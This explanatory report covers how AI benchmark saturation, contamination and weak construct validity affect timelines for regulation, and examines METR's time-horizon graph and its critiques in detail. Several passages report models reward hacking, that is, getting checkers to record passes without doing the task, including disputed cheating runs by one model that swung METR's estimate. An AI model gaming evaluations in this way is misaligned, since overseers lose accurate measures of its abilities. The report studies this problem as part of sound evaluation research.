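# How AI Benchmark Results Set Timelines for Regulation and Funding, and What Goes Wrong When the Benchmarks Saturate

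## How benchmarks work, why they saturate, and how a score comes to set a date

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model. Governments, safety institutes and funders use the same scores to judge how soon AI systems will be able to do dangerous things, and so when rules should start to apply and how fast to spend money on preparing. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called a timeline. Many timelines are based on benchmarks that become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Scores on a saturated benchmark provide little information about how capable the newest models are or how fast they are improving.

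### What a score is made of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 81.3% use exact match at least in part. Coding benchmarks instead run the model's program against a set of tests, and some benchmarks use human raters or a second model to mark the answers. The headline score is normally the share of items the model got right.

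Drawing a conclusion about the model from that share takes two steps. The first is to generalize from these 200 or 500 questions to all the questions of the same kind that the authors could have written, and statistics can be used to estimate the error. The second is to generalize from questions of that kind to the ability the benchmark is named for, and statistics is not much help with that.

Saturation is a loss of resolution that occurs when scores have no room left to rise, even if they are accurate. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, and it inflates the score because the model's answers come partly from memorization. Errors in the answer key cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, so the real maximum score is below 100%. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It can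 be weak even when the answer key is correct, the questions are new and scores have plenty of room to rise. These faults need different repairs. Harder questions restore resolution, for instance, but don't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

### The arithmetic of the ceiling

Take a benchmark of n questions and two models that score p₁ and p₂. The luck of which questions ended up in the test gives each score a standard error. For two independent scores, the standard error of the gap between them is

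SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the older model scores 96% and the newer one 98%. If p is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly, p(1 − p) is 0.0384 for the older model and 0.0196 for the newer one. Adding these, dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the scores, which is 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The 2-point gain is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they call a difference statistically significant.

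A common way to compare improvements at different points on the scale, taken from test theory, is to use the odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer. A score of 96% is 24 to 1 and a score of 98% is 49 to 1, so the newer model roughly doubled its odds (a factor of 2.04, or 0.71 in log-odds). The same improvement in the middle of the scale would take a model from 50% to 67%.

| 200 questions | Near the ceiling | Mid-scale |
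| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 96% to 98% | 50% to 67% |
| Correct answers | 192 to 196 | 100 to 134 |
| Odds | 24 to 49 | 1 to 2.04 |
| Gain | 2 points | 17 points |
| Standard error of the gain | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Gain in standard errors | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Differences between scores are harder to detect near the ceiling because of the term p(1 − p), where p is the score. This term is 0.25 at a score of 50% and only about 0.03 at 97%. For a given step in log-odds, the gap between two scores shrinks roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p). The steps from 50% to 67% and from 96% to 98% are about equal in log-odds, but a tester would need about 1,800 questions to see the second as clearly as 200 questions show the first.

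The formula treats the two scores as independent, but in practice both models answer the same questions. A paired comparison looks only at the questions on which the models differ, which removes much of the chance variation the scores share. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both cases and recommends reporting the paired one. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), better-controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller. Even so, a paired comparison would be too weak to show a real difference in this example. At best, the newer model correctly answers every question the older one did and four more. If the models were equally good, four differences would all favor the same model one time in eight, just as four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark authors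 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

More questions are one remedy and harder questions are the other. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model each item's usefulness as highest when its difficulty sits close to the ability of the best models, and falling off on both sides, since an item that every model passes separates them no better than one that every model fails. Contamination enters their model separately, as a discount on any item that models have already met. As models improve, the useful items are the ever harder ones, which few people can write and which cost more each time. (Their labour-market evidence comes from micro1, a vendor of expert data work, which has an interest in that conclusion. The point about difficulty doesn't depend on it.)

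MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, has been through the whole cycle. Guessing scores 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Gains were small after that, with GPT-4o scoring 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scoring 90.2% in 2025. Since 2024, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have all scored between 88% and 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the figure.

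MMLU also contains errors in around 6.5% of its questions, so the practical maximum score is about 93%. A model that scored much higher would probably have learned the answer key's mistakes along with the right answers. The errors can also make progress look smaller than it is. Assuming models earn no credit on the faulty questions, GPT-4 missed 7.6% of the valid ones and GPT-4.1 missed 3.5%, a drop of more than half, while the published score rose by less than four points.

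### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed. If the models are indistinguishable but their scores are still some way below that level, they call it stagnation. For each benchmark, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute an index, exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which they label high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above.

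The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The study gives that one-point gap a standard error of 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. This standard error is far larger than the formula above would produce, because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 500 questions counted, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, R rises to 1.4 and the index drops to 0.14. The study's scale classes that as low saturation, even though the gap is still less than two standard errors. When the study's sensitivity check used the full question count across the sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks from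 most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so it deserves more trust than the headline share.

The index is also high for tests on which models' scores have stalled well below the maximum. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination, had an index value of 0.99 even though the best models scored about 79%.

The study then asks what makes a benchmark last. Its text counts five hypotheses and its table lists six.

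| Hypothesis | What Akhtar and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference (56 public, 4 private) |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | A raw difference, largely explained by age: the English tests averaged 48.9 months old, the multilingual ones 32.9 |
| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert-written tests were less saturated at comparable ages; synthetic tests were too new to judge |
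| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open answers | No meaningful difference (28 closed, 31 open) |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | Saturation rose with age; popularity added nothing significant once they controlled for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference (14 templated, 46 not) |

The result on private test sets has drawn attention because keeping the questions secret is the standard defence against contamination. The study found no evidence that secrecy helps, but it included only four private benchmarks, too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. The result on expert-written tests is more encouraging, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard still separated the top models after long exposure. Crowdsourced tests tend to be older, however, so age also complicates the comparison between them and expert-written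 tests, as the paper acknowledges.

Age itself has a modest effect. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the trend is not statistically significant on its own. In a regression on all the factors together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Part of the effect of the number of questions is built in, because that number appears in the formula for the index. The saturation rate among young benchmarks is a problem for regulation because a law can easily take two years to pass, and a benchmark chosen when the law is drafted could be saturated by then.

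### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified had most of these faults. It consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers screened out defective problems from an earlier version, and companies came to report scores on it routinely when they launched models. The ability it measured also mattered for safety, because OpenAI tracks and forecasts autonomous coding under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

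The best score then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The slowdown could have come from the models or from the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The audit covered only hard problems, so its rate can't be applied to the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems it found are 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge of the tests would reach a ceiling at around 84%.

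Some models had prior knowledge of the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and in one, its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized parts of the benchmark. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the score on 23 February 2026 and recommended Scale AI's newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

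That advice lasted less than five months. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation; The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date as 8 July 2026. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The faults therefore raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others, and nobody can say by how much without checking each task.

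### A narrow score and a broad claim

The problem with GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), or at least with how people cite it, is one that an audit of the questions would not have exposed. The benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts, and people with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), examines three claims that a high score might support. The claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences mostly holds up. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, from other fields such as medicine and engineering and from open-ended questions. The claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning ability is largely unsupported, because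 nothing in the test shows that the skill carries over to areas such as logical puzzles or philosophy. Some AI developers have nevertheless described good GPQA results as graduate-level "scientific reasoning".

They object to the inference, and the objection applies even when the benchmark is good. Evidence for such inferences is thin across the field. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that regulators who take the broad claim at face value could restrict safe systems for no reason, or feel secure about unsafe ones.

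Saturation and weak construct validity can also mislead readers in opposite directions, even about the same 90% score. A saturated test hides real progress, while a test with weak validity can show progress that makes no difference outside the test.

### Three routes from a score to a decision

A score can trigger a duty written down beforehand. Forecasters can also use it as one point on a trend that they extend to a future date, and people can cite it as a reason to hurry.

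The duty usually depends on a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a rule, safeguard or review begins to apply. The voluntary form is the if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines it as a commitment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Its worked example is a model that could advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The notes specify a person with a college education but no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10%. Under the example commitment, a company may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to extract that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very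 unlikely to steal it.

The attraction is that people can sign the same text without agreeing on a timeline, whether they expect the ability next year or never. It requires little of the sceptics beyond testing. Planning still requires dates, however. A company that expects the ability in N years has to hire people and build safeguards by then, so it budgets according to its forecast. The idea spread quickly. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that followed and notes that regulators have since built on these frameworks.

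An if-then commitment is only as reliable as the test that triggers it. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make the weapon with and without the model, but that is too dangerous to run, so testers have mostly relied on question sets that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may or may not have it. Once the best models pass, the test can't establish whether they are safe or dangerous.

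Trend forecasts fail differently, because the projection depends on which years and which benchmark the forecaster uses. The best MMLU score rose by about 14 points a year between 2020 and 2023, and a straight line through those years reaches 100% in 2024. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose by about 2 points a year, which moves the date to around 2030. The faulty questions put 100% out of reach in either case. In coding, two benchmarks gave very different trends within about a year. Scores rose by 6 points in six months on SWE-bench Verified and by 57 points in eight months on SWE-bench Pro. A forecaster can avoid the fixed maximum by plotting an open-ended measure, such as the length of task a model can complete. Lee extends that trend to month-long tasks in 2028. Such a measure still needs tasks hard enough for the models to fail.

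Anthropic planned to cite results as a reason for urgency, which requires no formula. The company hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that this mostly did not happen. The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one weakened its case to outsiders. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer and now works at Anthropic, calls it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent harm and late enough to convince the world.

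The routes also leave different evidence of whether a score influenced a decision. With a written threshold, others can check the test, the result, and what the developer or regulator did next. A forecast at least gives a date, so others can see whether it moved when the scores did. A speech is weaker evidence, because a minister or foundation that mentions an alarming score may have decided months earlier for other reasons.

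## The METR time-horizon graph

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress that has no fixed maximum. For each model, it estimates a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so anyone can use their doubling time to project when models will complete tasks that take a person a week or a month. In early 2026, however, METR began to run out of tasks that the best models failed.

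### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. The suite METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result, and people and models attempt the same tasks.

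METR first measures how long the tasks take people by paying professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish them as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. A typical task had about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

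METR then gives each model tools and runs it on each task several times, typically six or eight. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text a model processes, and the token limit can affect the score. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the checker to record a pass without doing the task as intended, and rescore any runs where they find it. The final score for each run is either pass or fail.

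METR then fits a curve to each model's results. It assumes that the model's chance p of completing a task that takes people t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

and finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other probability p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β).

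Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model completes 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Since doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate by only ten percentage points, small errors in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If the true success rate at 12 hours were 45%, the horizon would be 8.6 hours.

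METR calculates a confidence interval by re-estimating the horizon many times on random resamples of the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task. A family is a group of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that one family can't dominate the estimate.

A time horizon of 12 hours means that a model can replace 12 hours of human labour half the time, not that it can work alone for 12 hours, as people often assume. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explains this in a METR note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), and adds that models usually finish much faster than people do. The figure also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The 50% is also an average over quite different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion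 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the doubling time fell

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. They repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later stopped reporting, using estimates of how long each problem would take a person, and found a doubling time of under three months. The choice of tasks could therefore change the measured rate by more than a factor of two.

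METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. METR then measured 14 models again.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using old estimates for models before 2023) |
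| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Under the new tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed at about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3, even though the models had not changed. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new estimate of 4.3 months, or 131 days, is just inside the original suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days.

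The choice of years matters even more than the choice of suite. On the same 228 tasks, a forecaster can justify a doubling time of 6.5 months by starting the trend line in 2019, 4.3 months by starting in 2023, or 2.9 months by starting in 2024. Other evidence also suggests that the recent pace was faster than the long-run one. Kwa counts a roughly sixfold rise in the nine months after the first paper, or a doubling every three and a half months.

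### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the original tasks that determined the horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of longer tasks, which lowered the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, on 20 February, METR added Opus 4.6 to the graph with a far wider interval. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and calls the benchmark nearly saturated.

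The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. If the horizon doubled every four months, models would take over 14 months to go from the bottom to the top. The interval also extends much further above 12 hours than below in absolute terms. This is because hundreds of runs on shorter tasks limit how low the horizon could be, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there are no failures on longer tasks to limit how high it could be.

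Saturation also made the result sensitive to choices that had hardly mattered before. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, reports that correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. If the correction cut it by the full 20%, the uncorrected figure was about 15 hours.

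Barry then tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation, including a statistical adjustment for errors in the human task times.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope β shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human task times | 7 h 38 min |
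| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for those errors | 5 h 20 min |

All of these estimates are lower than the published figure. The row on short tasks is the oddest, because a better record produces a lower 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Changing those failures to passes steepens the curve, which lowers the 50% horizon to 9 hours and nearly doubles the 80% horizon to over 2 hours. The shared slope predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method did.

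The estimate fell on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a handful of public problems in AI research engineering, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, simple checks found no sign of memorization, and the model is strong on similar problems elsewhere. Barry concludes that a few tasks can now change the result a great deal. Nearly every alternative estimate falls within the official interval, but this offers only some reassurance because the interval is so wide.

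In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only some of the suite's 31 long tasks were longer than that.

The measure broke down most clearly in June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's result ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. That is a factor of about 25, or more than four and a half doublings, and the higher figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. METR normally rescores reward hacks before fitting the curve. A few disputed runs make little difference when a model fails enough of the long tasks, but when it completes nearly all of them, those runs can determine whether the curve bends down at all. There is also no neutral way to count the disputed runs, because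 scoring them all as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and scoring them all as failures assumes it could not have done the work honestly.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the graph on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research.

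The update made two kinds of additions. The first is a set of tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, which allows the suite to measure longer horizons. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on these tasks, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is longer than any task in the old suite, so the old graph could not have shown that result with any confidence. The 3.6-month doubling time is shorter than the 4.3 months that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the years since 2023 but longer than the 2.9 months it gave since 2024, so whether it is an acceleration depends on which figure it is compared with.

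The second addition addresses the suite's construct validity with open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR's staff. Either way, the models improved within a year but still did not match their results in coding.

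Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, which suits coding and mathematics. The choice of a research direction can't be checked this way, or can be checked only years later. A 3.6-month doubling time suggests rapid automation of AI research if that research depends mostly on checkable work. If it depends mostly on choices like which direction to pursue, the graph may not measure what limits progress. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two weeks before the update, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approached the question from inside a company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

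### From 12 hours to a working month

Kwa considers the slope of the line and the date at which it reaches one month to be the most important results of the original paper. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, and the 2025 trend reaches that length in 2030. A horizon of h hours must double log₂(167/h) times to reach one month, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. A 12-hour horizon must double 3.8 times, which takes 26.6 months with a doubling time of seven months, 15.2 months with four, and 13.7 months with 3.6.

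The table starts from the beginning of February 2026 and repeats the calculation for both ends of Opus 4.6's interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 5.0 | December 2028 | September 2027 | July 2027 |
| 12 hours (estimate) | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
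| 66 hours (high end) | 1.3 | November 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 |

Using the fastest doubling time instead of the slowest brings the central date forward by 13 months. Using the high end of the interval instead of the low end brings the date forward by 13 months at the fastest pace and 25 months at the slowest. Uncertainty about where models stood in February 2026 therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about how fast they were improving, although public argument concentrates on the pace of improvement. The dates span two and a half years, and all of them come from one model's results on one suite.

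Even the slowest pace gives April 2028 for the central estimate, well before the paper's 2030, because Opus 4.6 was already far above the old trend line. Every date in the bottom row has already passed. With the frontier at about one working week in November 2026, 66 hours in February looks much too high. From 40 hours, a one-month time horizon is about two doublings away, which would take a little over seven months at the new pace.

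Reaching 167 hours would have no obvious meaning, though. Kwa points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, while most months-long human projects require collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might need regular feedback from a manager to complete a three-year project, or it might need no manager. METR has no tasks with a human in the loop that could distinguish these cases.

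### How the graph reached governments

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the main official document that uses the graph. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on the graph and its policy implications, calls the graph a key reference for the report. The report's 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for firm evidence may allow serious harm before any protection is in place.

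A doubling time gives a rough estimate of how much models will improve while a law is being written. If a law takes two years from draft to vote and the doubling time is seven months, the models it governs will have time horizons about 11 times as long as those its drafters studied. With a four-month doubling time, the factor is 64. That favours acting early, or at least writing rules that don't depend on current abilities. But the trend line is less certain at its recent end. METR can be confident that models in 2025 outperformed those of 2020, but much less confident about the newest model, which is the one a regulator has to decide about.

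Advocates have also brought the graph into politics. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the push for a slowdown in AI development, before the push became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. They name Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among those who took up the cause, and mention a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped organize climate policy. Forecasters also rely on the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". These examples show that the graph changed how people argued, but they don't link a specific time horizon to a specific rule or budget.

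### Objections and METR's replies

The sparse human timings drew criticism early. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post, noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model failed every task between two and four hours, but that range had only six samples, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that the failures reflected the topic, since developers may hold back dangerous cyber skills, and that a company could easily raise its models' horizon by training on such contests.

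Human completion times for the longest tasks are even less reliable, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Barry finds that 80% of METR's estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value, and 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. When Barry capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

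Kwa replies that such errors have little effect on the doubling time. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so mistaking a 10-hour task for a 20-hour one hardly changes the slope of the trend line. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, supports him. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts, which METR doesn't do, raised them by 28 to 47%.

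Neither defence fully applies to the recent acceleration. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that if METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, which could change the estimated doubling time. METR's public data isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

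For officials who care about reliability, the 80% horizon seems more useful, but even its definition is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) distinguishes two meanings. The first is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The second is the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task, which is shorter because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest raise it. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, Moss's estimate was about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's was 42 minutes. METR's side replied that its method is closer to the second definition, but was unsure why Moss's figure was so low.

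Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most thorough re-analysis in October 2026. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible one, f, shared by all 26 models in the data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and the data determine the shape of f. They also fitted a fuller version in which every task has its own difficulty. The line was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises and look identical on METR's graph.

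The new curves beat a shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used to test predictions on held-out tasks. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these fall outside METR's own intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so the re-analysis gives little reason to doubt the 2026 estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted rescaled ability α instead of converting it into time, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). METR's graph may therefore be a good measure of ability with a slightly wrong label on its vertical axis.

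METR had partly anticipated this. In January 2026 Kwa recommended a flexible curve to anyone with a large enough benchmark, and explained that METR had kept the simple one because it was easy to understand and there were too few tasks to fit much more. Barry tried flexible curves in March, but fitted a separate one to each model, and they predicted no better than the simple one. Sharing one curve across all the models seems to have made the difference. Longer tasks remain a concern, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond the 30 hours they could examine. If difficulty stayed flat between, say, one week and one month, models would get through that range quickly, and if it rose steeply, they would take a long time. In either case the extrapolation to 167 hours would be wrong.

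Another complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions, need no background knowledge and have answers a program can check, which is seldom true of real jobs. METR agrees with most of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and reports that performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Horizons also vary by field. Kwa notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. He also notes that OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs. METR again points to the trend in its defence, because it found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels.

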